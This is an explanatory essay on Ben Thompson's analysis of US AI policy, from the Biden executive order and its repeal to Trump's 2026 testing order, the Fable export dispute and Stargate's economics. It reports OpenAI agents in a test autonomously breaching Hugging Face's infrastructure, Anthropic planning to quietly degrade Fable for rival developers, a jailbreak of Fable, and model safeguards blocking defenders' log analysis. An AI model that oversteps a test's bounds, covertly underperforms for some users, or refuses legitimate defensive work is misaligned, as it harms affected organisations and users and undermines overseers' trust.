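# Ben Thompson on the Trump administration's AI policy, Stargate and the AI Action Plan

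## Thompson, the Biden order and its repeal

Ben Thompson is a technology analyst who writes Stratechery, a subscription newsletter on the business and strategy of technology companies. In 2025 he commented on the shift in US federal AI policy from the Biden administration, which had treated advanced AI largely as a risk to monitor, to the Trump administration, which treated it as a competition to win. President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. The next day the White House hosted the announcement of Stargate, a private venture to build AI data centres, and in July it published the AI Action Plan, which contained more than 90 federal actions.

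Thompson started Stratechery in 2013 and has worked on it full-time since 2014. He previously worked at Microsoft and at Automattic, where he worked on WordPress.com, and interned at Apple. According to his *About* page, he has subscribers in more than 85 countries, including technology executives, venture capitalists and investors. He does no consulting and owns no individual stocks in companies he writes about. He usually explains a company's position on a public question by what it sells and where it stands in the market. In Stratechery's *Attenuating Innovation (AI)*, written in the week of the Biden order, he said it is always necessary to "carefully examine the motivations of a self-interested actor". He applied this rule to the AI companies that were asking Washington for regulation and alleged regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage.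 This approach helps predict who will lobby for what, but it can't show whether a lobbyist's warning is true.

Stratechery's weekly Articles are free, while its Updates are for paying subscribers, who in 2021 paid $12 a month or $120 a year, according to Fortune's *Ben Thompson / Stratechery*. *Attenuating Innovation (AI)*, *A Chance to Build* (November 2024) and *DeepSeek FAQ* (27 January 2025) are free. Thompson's pieces on Trump's Silicon Valley supporters, JD Vance, the 2024 election and Stargate are Updates. Non-subscribers see only the title and a sentence or two of summary, which gives his topic and main judgement but not his reasoning. The Updates are also more tentative. In *American Disruption*, a free Stratechery article from 2025, Thompson wrote that he does "much more musing" in them.

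### What the Biden order required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch. It draws on powers the president already has, and a successor can withdraw it with a signature. Most of Biden's order assigned work to federal agencies. For its main demands on AI developers, it relied on the Defense Production Act, a statute that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence.

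Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or planning to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term covered broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could do well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

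Such a company had to report its training activities and how it secured them. It also had to report who owned and held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs) and how it protected them. A model has open weights when its developer publishes these parameters, so that anyone can run or modify it. The company also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and what it had done in response. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote guidance on such testing, the company had to report any results it already had on biological weapons, software exploits, self-replication and the use of tools to influence real or virtual events.

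Biden set interim thresholds, which Commerce could later redefine:

- any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations;
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10²³ operations;
- any computing cluster in a single data centre, with fast internal networking, that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. Its owner had to report where it was and how much computing power it held.

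A cluster exactly at the cluster threshold, running at full capacity, would take about eleven and a half days to reach the training threshold. Both thresholds were high for the time. In Stratechery's *DeepSeek FAQ*, Thompson wrote that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of December 2024 that he judged competitive with leading American ones, took about 333 billion operations for each of the 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text) on which it trained. The total was roughly 5 × 10²⁴ operations, a twentieth of the training threshold. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips ran at about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, one twenty-fifth of the cluster threshold. An American start-up that trained the same model on the same equipment would have had nothing to report under the interim thresholds.

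The order required companies to tell the government what they were doing, but they did not need a licence to release models or an official's approval to proceed. A developer with alarming test results had to report them but could still publish the model. In 2023 Thompson wrongly wrote in Stratechery that companies could exceed the order's limits if "registered and approved". The thresholds were not limits, and companies did not need approval to exceed them. *Reactions to the Executive Order*, a survey of commentary from the same period, more accurately described the order as placing "very mild reporting requirements" on a few giant corporations.

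The order gave agencies a much longer list of tasks. Within 270 days, NIST had to produce guidelines for red-teaming and safe development, and the Department of Energy had to plan tools for testing whether models could generate nuclear, biological or chemical threats. Agencies that regulate critical infrastructure had to assess within 90 days, and then every year, how AI might make it more vulnerable. The Treasury had to report on AI and cybersecurity in banks, and other officials had to run pilot projects that used AI to find flaws in government software. After Homeland Security had written safety guidelines for infrastructure operators, the White House was to coordinate steps to make all or part of them mandatory. That plan was better evidence for critics worried about where the order was heading than the computing thresholds were.

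### The repeal and the replacement

Trump revoked the Biden order through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), which lists it as item 59 of 78. Trump's stated reasons concern diversity programmes, the border, climate policy and inflation, and AI comes up only in the title of the listed item. The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports from developers. It did not by itself undo what agencies had already done under the Biden order, so Trump told two White House policy directors to review those actions and to rescind, replace or amend them "as appropriate". In March he also informed Congress that the national emergency over foreign cyberattacks remained in force. Barack Obama had declared that emergency in 2015, and the Biden order had amended it.

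The Trump administration's replacement, *Executive Order 14179* (2025), came three days later, in January. It set a national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Its text describes Biden's order as already revoked, and it started a second, more specific review of actions taken under that order. Three senior advisers had to identify any that might obstruct the new policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so, and grant whatever exemptions the law allowed in the meantime. The budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how federal agencies use and buy AI. The advisers had 180 days to write an action plan.

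None of this imposed a new duty on AI companies. In *The Trump AI Executive Order* (2025), the law firm Arnold & Porter told clients that developers should generally expect less federal oversight. It added that many might prudently continue as before, because state and foreign laws still applied. Colorado and Utah had significant AI statutes, California had passed more than a dozen AI laws in 2024, and the European Union had its AI Act. The firm saw almost no change for businesses that only used AI.

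The two orders give the terms "safety-focused" and "competitiveness-focused" a fairly exact meaning. Under his safety-focused policy, Biden asked the largest developers to disclose what they were training and what their tests had found, and he asked agencies to write standards and look for hazards. Under his competitiveness-focused policy, Trump asked developers for no disclosure and asked agencies to find and remove the government's own obstacles to AI development. The labels describe emphasis, since Biden also wanted American leadership in AI and told agencies to address the risk that dominant firms would use their hold on chips, computing power and data against competitors. Trump also listed national security among the aims of AI dominance.

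### What survived

Some Biden-era policy fell outside both orders. Frazier (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, pointed out that Trump had not rescinded Biden's January 2025 order on energy and data centres, perhaps because he wanted the industry to grow. Neither order changed the chip controls, the US export rules that limit which AI chips and chipmaking machines firms may sell abroad, especially to China. The Biden administration had extended these controls, also in January 2025. According to a summary in Stratechery's *Regulation* listing, Thompson thought the motivation for the extension made sense but found the precedent worrying.

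The Trump administration kept the federal AI testing body but renamed it. The Biden administration had created the US AI Safety Institute in the wake of its order, to check that leading models did not pose excessive risks to society. On 3 June 2025, in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. He said innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards", as MeriTalk reported in *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, but the institute's job changed less than his words suggested. CAISI stayed inside NIST and, as NIST (2025) described it, became industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI systems. Lutnick wanted it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical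 weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). Biden's definition of a dangerous model also included all three.

In June 2026 Trump signed an order encouraging developers of the most advanced models to give the government access 30 days before release. Developers may refuse, whereas the Biden order compelled them to report. An earlier outline of Trump's order had asked for 90 days, Defense One (2026) reported, and the final text forbids agencies to impose licensing or preclearance. Some of the order's tasks resemble those in the Biden order, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In August the administration settled the details of voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities, according to Rozen (2026) in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official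 says*. Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their systems had breached other companies' networks. The White House had still not published the testing framework in September, CBS News found in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### What Thompson expected, and what he wrote about the repeal

Thompson's comments on Trump before the inauguration deal mostly with antitrust, trade and the interests of particular companies. In July 2024 Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, endorsed Trump. *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes them as saying that the future of their business was "literally at stake". Thompson agreed that they were acting for their business. The summary of his Update in Stratechery (2024) calls the endorsement "a narrow expression of naked self-interest",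 and adds that the real story was why self-interest had overcome the industry's political inertness. He had applied the same test of self-interest to OpenAI and its peers the year before, but Andreessen and Horowitz wanted less regulation.

That same month, Thompson wrote about JD Vance, Trump's running mate and a former venture capitalist. At an event that The Verge covered in *J.D. Vance is anti-Big Tech, pro-crypto*, Vance had praised Lina Khan, Biden's combative antitrust regulator, as "doing a pretty good job". Thompson concluded that Vance's antitrust views would not please the largest technology companies and that "little tech", the start-ups and their backers, was a more natural constituency for him.

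After the election in November, Thompson advised readers in his Update to judge the coming administration's effect on technology by the policies of Trump's first term. Those policies were a reasonable guide to tariffs and China but offered little on AI models, since the term ended almost two years before the release of ChatGPT. The notes for the accompanying episode of Sharp Tech, Thompson's podcast with Andrew Sharp, list mergers, TikTok, cryptocurrency, European regulators and Elon Musk among the topics, but not AI safety rules. Thompson's free article that month, *A Chance to Build*, was about trade. He later described it in Stratechery as "deeply pessimistic" about Trump's plans, and regretted a title and conclusion that had tried to find some positives. Trump had promised during the campaign to rescind the Biden order, but no public summary of Thompson's work from these months shows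 him predicting that Trump would do so or what would follow.

Thompson does not appear to have written a piece about the repeal at the time. No title or summary in the archive of his posts for the second half of January 2025 or the start of February is about it. Sharp's round-ups of the two weeks, *OpenAI, Microsoft and The State of AI* and *The World Discovers DeepSeek*, are mostly about Stargate and DeepSeek. Thompson may have mentioned the repeal in the "Preparing for Trump" segment of a subscriber podcast from inauguration week, or in the body of an Update.

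The free article in which Thompson came closest to judging the repeal was *DeepSeek FAQ*, published on Stratechery a week after the revocation. Half joking, he called the Biden order the "greatest crime" that OpenAI had committed, but he did not mention that the order was no longer in force. In his account, the Chinese company DeepSeek had defeated the policy by releasing a strong model with open weights. It had "just obliterated" the moat that American labs had lobbied the government to enforce, he wrote. He also urged Americans to stop campaigning for regulations. He published no verdict on the repeal itself, though these remarks suggest that he was glad to see the order go.

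## The argument that early regulation protects incumbents

Thompson disliked the Biden order because of the argument he made in *Attenuating Innovation (AI)*, his 2023 Stratechery article. He argued that nobody can foresee how people will use a new technology, and that rules written before the products exist lock in today's guesses. He also argued that rules favour established firms, and that the AI leaders who had raised the alarm in Washington stood to gain from regulation.

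### The case in 2023

Thompson took the first premise from the history of the smartphone. At a conference in 2007, a few months after Apple introduced the iPhone, the journalist Walt Mossberg asked Bill Gates and Steve Jobs what a pocket device would do in five years. Gates listed functions such as navigation, payments and photography, but expected people to keep doing their serious work on something larger. Jobs said he didn't know, because five years earlier he would not have expected maps on a phone. Thompson preferred Jobs's answer. He argued that people keep inventing uses for technologies as well as the technologies themselves, so the art lies in "editing after the invention, not before".

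Thompson thought the Biden administration had behaved like Gates, in that its officials could picture a spreadsheet putting bookkeepers out of work but not the industries that spreadsheets would make possible. He endorsed an essay by Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, who argued that AI had barely reached the market and so had caused no problems there that rules could be based on. Sinofsky wrote that anyone who thought there was already enough evidence should present it to the legislature. Thompson accepted a role for regulation but called it "a blunt instrument best applied after the invention, like an editor".

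Thompson stated the third premise only as a condition, writing "if you accept the premise that regulation locks in incumbents". The closest he came to evidence was a passage from an older Update about Senator Amy Klobuchar, who had celebrated new technology regulation. In the passage, he wrote that IBM was the only technology company among the ten most valuable companies in 1991, and that the industry had since outgrown the rest with little regulation. He added that he was not claiming the lack of regulation had caused the growth.

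The fourth premise concerned a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published in May 2023. Its signatories said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Gregory Allen, a policy analyst, told Thompson in an interview that the statement had made a huge impression in Washington. Thompson then counted the signatories by employer.

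| Company | Signatories | Most senior | Position in the market, according to Thompson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 81 | Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | Strong technology, but slow to release it because of its business model |
| OpenAI | 30 | Sam Altman, chief executive | In the lead with consumers and developers |
| Anthropic | 15 | Dario Amodei, chief executive | Second, with deals with Google and Amazon |
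| Microsoft | 7 | Kevin Scott, chief technology officer | Making money from AI without controlling its own models |
| Meta | 2 | Nobody of prominence | Gradually opening its models to others |
| Apple and Amazon | 0 | | Waiting for the market to come to them |

Thompson called this reading "ultra-cynical". He wrote that the early winners seemed the most eager to alarm Washington, yet were not alarmed enough to stop their own work. He again used Gates as an example. In 2019 Gates had blamed the antitrust case against Microsoft for the company's failure in phones. Thompson dismissed this because Microsoft had released its mobile system in 2000, eight years before the first Android device. He thought Gates was too involved in the failure to explain it honestly, and he was just as wary of the reasons AI companies gave for their own actions.

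### The case after DeepSeek

Thompson returned to the argument in January 2025, a week after Trump revoked the Biden order. In the Stratechery article *DeepSeek FAQ*, he quoted his 2023 paragraph about the early winners and said it had been about OpenAI specifically and the San Francisco AI community more broadly. He blamed OpenAI's warnings for the order, which explains his joke that it was the company's greatest crime.

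He traced the strategy back to 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use it to generate deceptive or abusive text. OpenAI said this would give researchers more time to discuss the implications. Thompson pointed out that six years later, anyone could download the weights of a far better model, made in China. He said OpenAI's "gambit for control", enforced by the US government, had "utterly failed".

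The history doesn't quite support Thompson. OpenAI chose to hold back GPT-2 four years before the Biden order, and Biden never forbade anyone to publish weights. An American start-up could have trained DeepSeek's model without having to file a report. DeepSeek hurt the American labs commercially because customers could now run a comparable model themselves, but the Biden order had given those labs little protection in the first place. Thompson's argument works better against licensing, which Altman proposed to a Senate committee in May 2023 and Biden did not adopt.

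Thompson wrote in the article that he understood the concern about AI doom, and that AI systems were already starting to train one another. But he argued that "there is no stopping this train", and that this was why openness was important. The world needed more AIs, he wrote, "not an unaccountable board ruling all of us".

Even if AI is unstoppable, there may be a point in finding out what the models can do, which was the purpose of Biden's reporting duty. The argument for openness assumes that widely available models will keep one another in check. That is plausible in cybersecurity, where defenders can use the same model as attackers to find and repair flaws, but less so for biological weapons, because producing and distributing a vaccine would still take time even if every laboratory had a good model.

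JD Vance, by then vice-president, made a similar argument at the AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said that when a large incumbent asks for safety rules, governments should consider whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. It is unclear whether Thompson commented on the speech.

### How well the premises hold up

A warning can be true even if the company giving it stands to profit. Thompson's count is a reason to look for evidence from people with less at stake, and some of them had signed the same statement, including the university researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. His explanation could also be adapted to almost any count. In his account, OpenAI signed because it was ahead and Google because it was slow. He also made no adjustment for how many AI researchers each company employed. In his defence, he never wrote that AI was safe because Altman had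 something to gain. Allen had told him that Washington paid attention because chief executives had signed, so it was reasonable to ask what those executives wanted.

The smartphone story is good evidence that experts predict badly, but it provides little evidence about regulation. Thompson himself says the antitrust case was not why Microsoft lost the phone market, and Microsoft's mistake mainly hurt Microsoft. Waiting to make corrections afterwards does more damage when a product can seriously harm outsiders before anyone corrects it.

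Rules can favour large firms because the cost of complying is partly fixed. If a report costs $1 million a year to prepare, a company with $1 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on the report, while a start-up with $10 million spends 10%. The thresholds in Biden's order exempted such start-ups, however, so the burden fell only on the leading companies and was modest. Thompson's best reply is that founders and investors plan for the rules they expect. Commerce could have lowered the thresholds, and companies that only had to report could later have been required to ask permission.

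The thresholds support his premise that early regulation locks in today's guesses. Fourteen months after officials set them, DeepSeek produced a competitive model using far less computation than they specified. A rule that counts operations gets less accurate as developers become more efficient. Biden had partly anticipated this, and his order (Federal Register, 2023) told Commerce to update the definitions regularly. Trump revoked the order before anyone could see how well that would work.

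Thompson's claim about the harms themselves has held up worst. He wrote in 2023 that many of those on Biden's list, such as building a bomb, synthesising dangerous chemicals or conducting cyberattacks, were "already trivially accomplished on today's Internet". But Biden's definition required more of a model than providing information. It had to substantially lower the barrier for non-experts making weapons, for example, or automatically find and exploit software flaws across a wide range of targets, which a web page explaining an attack cannot do.

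By 2025 developers were reporting that models might meet this standard. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May under stricter safeguards as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model would give meaningful help to someone with basic training who wanted to make such weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model would give such help, and Thompson distrusts the company's motives.

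The evidence on hacking is much stronger. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to a news report quoted in Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, Hugging Face said that an "autonomous" system of AI agents had breached its production infrastructure.

Thompson had changed his position on hacking a month earlier. In June he wrote in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that he could "certainly buy the case" that Anthropic's newest models were better at finding and exploiting security flaws, and that the company's cautious release had been justified. He could fairly say that his earlier claim was about the models of 2023, and that a government following his advice would have acted once the danger was visible. The Trump administration did something close to that in 2026.

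### Oversight after invention in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public because of its hacking abilities. According to the Stratechery summary of his Update, Thompson saw reasons for scepticism but thought there were "even deeper concerns" if Anthropic was right. In the weeks that followed, some administration officials compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that both the May draft and the final text of the order ruled this out.

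Trump signed the final version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gives officials 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, and may help choose which partners get it early. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Other sections create a clearinghouse to coordinate fixes for software flaws, and help organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks obtain defensive tools.

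Trump's test measures what a model can do, whereas Biden's interim thresholds measured how much computing went into it. This partly answers Thompson's complaint about guessing in advance. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) calls the benchmark a sturdier basis for reviewing models than Biden's order, and the "scaffolding" that a workable mandatory regime would need. Outsiders may struggle to check its results because the process is classified. Thezvi's *AI #172* reports that the government also told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations.

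The lobbying over the order resembled the pattern Thompson had described in 2023. The Washington Times (2026) reported that OpenAI supported the order, and that others said the opposition to the draft came from Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Musk's and Zuckerberg's companies trailed OpenAI in the market for advanced models. This is some evidence that leaders tolerate oversight better than challengers, though it can't show that a voluntary scheme would have kept the challengers behind.

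Thompson's rule does not settle whether he should approve of such testing. A finished but unreleased model is already an invention, but it is not yet on the market, and Sinofsky wanted to wait for products that were. No title or summary in Stratechery's listing of AI posts for June mentions the order.

### The dispute over Fable

About a week after Trump signed, Anthropic, an incumbent, moved to protect its lead without any help from a regulator. When it released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards for the general public, it said it would quietly make the model less effective for anyone using it to develop rival frontier models. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After criticism, it agreed to tell users and to pass such requests to an older model instead. In his Update of 10 June, according to Stratechery, Thompson found Fable very capable but said it set "some troubling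 new precedents". In a passage quoted by the blogger Manton Reece (2026), he saw the restriction as "a hard-nosed but understandable business decision to cut off would-be competitors", while Anthropic's supporters considered it a regrettable safety decision.

On 12 June the administration ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those Anthropic employed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to switch both models off for every customer to comply. The government believed someone had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Thompson had made a similar argument in 2023, that officials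 were alarmed by something people could already get elsewhere.

A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the concerns, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 100 cybersecurity experts called for a reversal. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

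The ban was far more drastic than anything in the Biden order, and it came ten days after Trump had disclaimed mandatory licensing. Section 3(c) did not prevent it, because the administration relied on export controls, a separate power. The ban was also oversight after invention. Anthropic objected to the procedure. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Sinofsky had also wanted the legislature to decide.

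Thompson had argued in March that a clash of this kind was unavoidable, in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, after the government stopped working with Anthropic in a dispute over military use of its models. As the podcast host Robert Wiblin summarised the reasoning, Amodei compares AI to nuclear weapons, and if he is right, any company that builds it is acquiring power that could rival the US military's. Thompson made the same point on 15 June in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*. He wrote that critics who said Mythos was not powerful enough to justify the ban were overlooking that a later model would be. Two days later, according to the summary of his Update, he thought the administration was "very likely wrong about Fable", but that this was "ultimately Anthropic's responsibility".

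In the same article, Thompson revised his view of the labs' motives. In 2023 he had treated their warnings as probable cover for their interests. Now he wrote that Anthropic "really believes" its safety claims, and that this sincerity let it pursue policies that also happened to be good for business. His example was its decision to keep all customers' Fable data for 30 days. Anthropic said it needed the data to detect jailbreaks, but Thompson expected it to eventually train on the data. He both respected and feared how well Anthropic's beliefs fitted its business, because people convinced of their own good intentions can justify a great deal. This argument is better than the one from 2023 because it holds even if nobody is lying, though it doesn't settle whether the dangers are real.

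### Hugging Face and after

Hugging Face's security team first tried to analyse the July break-in with leading American models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The team then ran GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese lab Z.ai, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 logs. In *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, Thompson blamed the administration's "panicked response" to Fable. He said the administration's directives had effectively banned defenders from using Fable or OpenAI's Sol for cybersecurity, and he called for looser restrictions and for American open models that could compete with China's.

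He probably blamed the administration too much. Commerce had lifted its restrictions on Fable by then, and Anthropic had said in its 12 June reply to the ban that many users already found its safeguards too broad. The labs' own caution was part of the obstacle. Still, he makes a good practical point that locking defenders out of the best models makes everyone less safe if attackers can get capable ones anyway.

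The break-in is harder to reconcile with his rule about timing. The attack came out of a developer's own test, so a regulator who waited for problems with products on the market would not have been watching for it. Biden's reporting duty did cover red-team results and security during development, although a report would not have stopped the agents. Thompson wrote an Update about the incident later that week. Its takeaways were "more encouraging than people realize", according to the weekly summary by Thompson and Sharp, in which Sharp called the episode "arguably reassuring" about fears that AI models will pursue goals of their own. The summary doesn't give Thompson's reasons.

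In September Thompson applied the incumbency argument to Amodei's call to "pace the frontier" of AI development. He first judged the proposal unrealistic and "mostly geared to political control of AI". A week later he allowed that it might be sincere, but added that a slower pace would also be strategically useful to the leading labs. That month Anthropic withdrew its data-retention policy for Fable. In Stratechery, Thompson attributed the withdrawal to Anthropic's need to make money and strong competition from OpenAI. He presented it as the market correcting an unpopular policy. But if Anthropic was right in June that it needed the data to catch attackers, competition had removed a safeguard that a rule applying to every lab might have kept.

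## Stargate as a private bet on being first

On 21 January 2025, the day after he revoked the Biden order, Trump hosted Sam Altman of OpenAI, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank at the White House, where they announced Stargate. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) describes a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in American data centres for OpenAI, and to begin deploying $100 billion immediately. SoftBank was responsible for the finances and OpenAI for operations, with Son as chairman. SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment firm in Abu Dhabi, were to provide the first equity. Arm, Microsoft and Nvidia joined as technology partners. According to Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* (2025), SoftBank had to raise some of the first $100 billion as debt from outside lenders.

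The federal government contributed no money. Nover explains in *What Stargate means for Donald Trump, OpenAI, and Silicon Valley* that the partners had been working on the deal for months before Trump took office. Builders had been at work on the first site, in Abilene, Texas, since the previous summer. According to Data Center Dynamics, the site was probably an existing Oracle project, which Oracle leased from the developer Crusoe. Scott Bade, an analyst at Eurasia Group, told Nover that the event was "really more about branding it with the White House imprimatur" than about any real role for Trump. *The Stargate Project* (Nusca, 2025) reported that Trump did promise executive orders to ensure that the new data centres would have enough energy. Those orders could help the later sites a lot, but the partners had chosen the first one without them.

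### Why SoftBank paid and Microsoft did not

Thompson's Update on the announcement was mostly about Microsoft, which had been OpenAI's largest investor and exclusive cloud supplier. The summary on Stratechery's *Stargate* page says the announcement and a revised contract with Microsoft marked "the end of the relevant portion of their partnership". The contract ended Microsoft's exclusivity, although OpenAI still expected to use more of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, as TechRadar's *OpenAI signs deal with Oracle, Softbank for $500bn expansion across US* notes. Microsoft therefore remained a supplier and shareholder, but OpenAI no longer depended on it for the next generation of data centres.

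Sharp said Thompson thought the two companies now had misaligned goals, and that the main conclusion of their podcast that week was that both had chosen rationally. The episode had a segment on the "risks and rationale" of Stargate, and Thompson also discussed the venture in an interview with the investors Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman. The public summaries of the podcast and the interview don't include what he thought the risks were.

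He gave his economic reasoning a few days later in *DeepSeek FAQ*, on Stratechery. Microsoft wanted to provide inference, which means running finished models for customers. It was much less keen to pay for $100 billion data centres to train leading models that were "likely to be commoditized long before that $100 billion is depreciated". A product is commoditized when competing versions become interchangeable, so sellers can no longer charge extra for theirs. Depreciation spreads an asset's cost over its working life. If a $100 billion data centre lasts five years, for example, its owner needs to recover $20 billion a year. If rivals match the owner's models after one year, the other $80 billion has to be recovered at prices that competition has pushed down.

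Thompson expected rivals to catch up quickly because of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. He wrote that the leading labs were paying to advance the technology while everyone else was "free-riding on their investment".

SoftBank's decision made sense to Thompson on a different assumption, that AI was close to a takeoff in which systems help to train better systems. In that case, there would be "real returns towards being first". A leader whose models speed up its own research might stay ahead of anyone copying last year's version. Son's remarks at the White House fit this explanation. Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying, "I think AGI is coming very, very soon," meaning artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He expected superintelligence to follow. Thompson inferred that the first company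 to build it would keep the profits, but Son did not say so.

Thompson partly shared the assumption. He wrote that it "definitely" seemed that AGI was close, and he counted the race to takeoff among OpenAI's reasons for hope. But he also described how the company could succeed without winning the race, by selling subscriptions and advertising to ChatGPT's users even if its models were no better than anyone else's. He explained why an investor might back Stargate but didn't say he would do so himself.

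Thompson's account of Microsoft is a little too simple. In 2023 and 2024 the company planned and built the two largest data centres in the world at the same time, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, and OpenAI trained on Microsoft's clusters. Microsoft had been willing to pay for training on an enormous scale and was still spending heavily in January 2025, but it declined to take the next, much larger step for a partner that was also becoming a competitor. Thompson's sentence about depreciation also leaves out that a data centre outlasts the models trained in it, so its owner can use it to train a successor or serve customers. The danger he describes is greatest for an owner that has to keep replacing its models and never stays ahead long enough to charge a premium.

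### What DeepSeek's $5.576 million paid for

Six days after the Stargate announcement, investors sold technology shares because DeepSeek seemed to have trained a competitive model for less than $6 million. Thompson took the figure from DeepSeek's paper on its V3 model and showed how the company had reached it. DeepSeek trained the model on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until the US tightened its chip controls in October 2023.

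| Stage of training | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending how much text the model can handle at once | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Final adjustments | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The first row follows from DeepSeek's rate of 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens and comes to about 54 days with 2,048 chips running together. Thompson found the total plausible given the model's design. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, and DeepSeek did its calculations at low numerical precision, which reduces the computing needed.

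The $2 is an assumed rental price, so the total is what the final run would have cost someone renting the chips. It doesn't include earlier research, failed experiments or the chips needed to serve users. It also excludes R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built on V3, which set off the market's reaction. Thompson told readers that they could not "replicate DeepSeek the company for $5.576 million". Stargate's first $100 billion is about 18,000 times that figure, but it would cover buildings, power equipment and years of research and customer use rather than one training run.

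Some commentators still thought DeepSeek had shown the spending to be pointless. Where's Your Ed At's *Deep Impact* argued that the whole boom was based on the premise that nobody could build such models without spending huge sums, and that investors were reasonably asking "did we just waste $200 billion?" Nover thought demand for data centres might collapse if DeepSeek was telling the truth.

Thompson gave several reasons to expect otherwise, although he was writing about Nvidia's prospects, not Stargate's. DeepSeek's methods might produce still better models on more powerful chips. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, get better results by using more computing on each question. Cheaper inference should also lead people to use more of it, an effect that economists call the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century observation that efficient steam engines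 increased coal consumption. But if each query takes a tenth of the computing, total demand rises only if people make more than ten times as many queries.

Demand has supported his view so far. By April 2026 he was writing about a shortage of computing power, which he attributed largely to reasoning models and to agents that run continuously without a person involved. These arguments support building data centres in general, but they offer much weaker support for the bet on being first, since a company can fill its data centres with customers and still earn little if ten others offer an equally good model. Cheap training makes this more likely because it lets more companies compete.

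### Whether the partners had the money

Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, wrote within hours of the announcement that "they don't have the money". He said he had it on good authority that SoftBank had secured less than $10 billion, a tenth of the first instalment. Altman replied, "Wrong, as you surely know," and invited Musk to visit the site already under construction. He added that what was great for the country was not always best for Musk's companies.

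Both had a point, according to Patel, Knuhtsen and colleagues (2025) in *OpenAI Stargate Joint Venture Demystified*. SoftBank did not have "anywhere close to the money required", they wrote, but the Texas cluster was real. They considered only the first phase certain, and it accounted for part of the $100 billion. Altman's invitation was relevant to whether one site was being built, but not to how SoftBank would pay for the others. SoftBank did not need all the cash at the start, though. Developers often borrow against a long lease, and lenders then care mostly about whether the tenant can pay the rent for many years.

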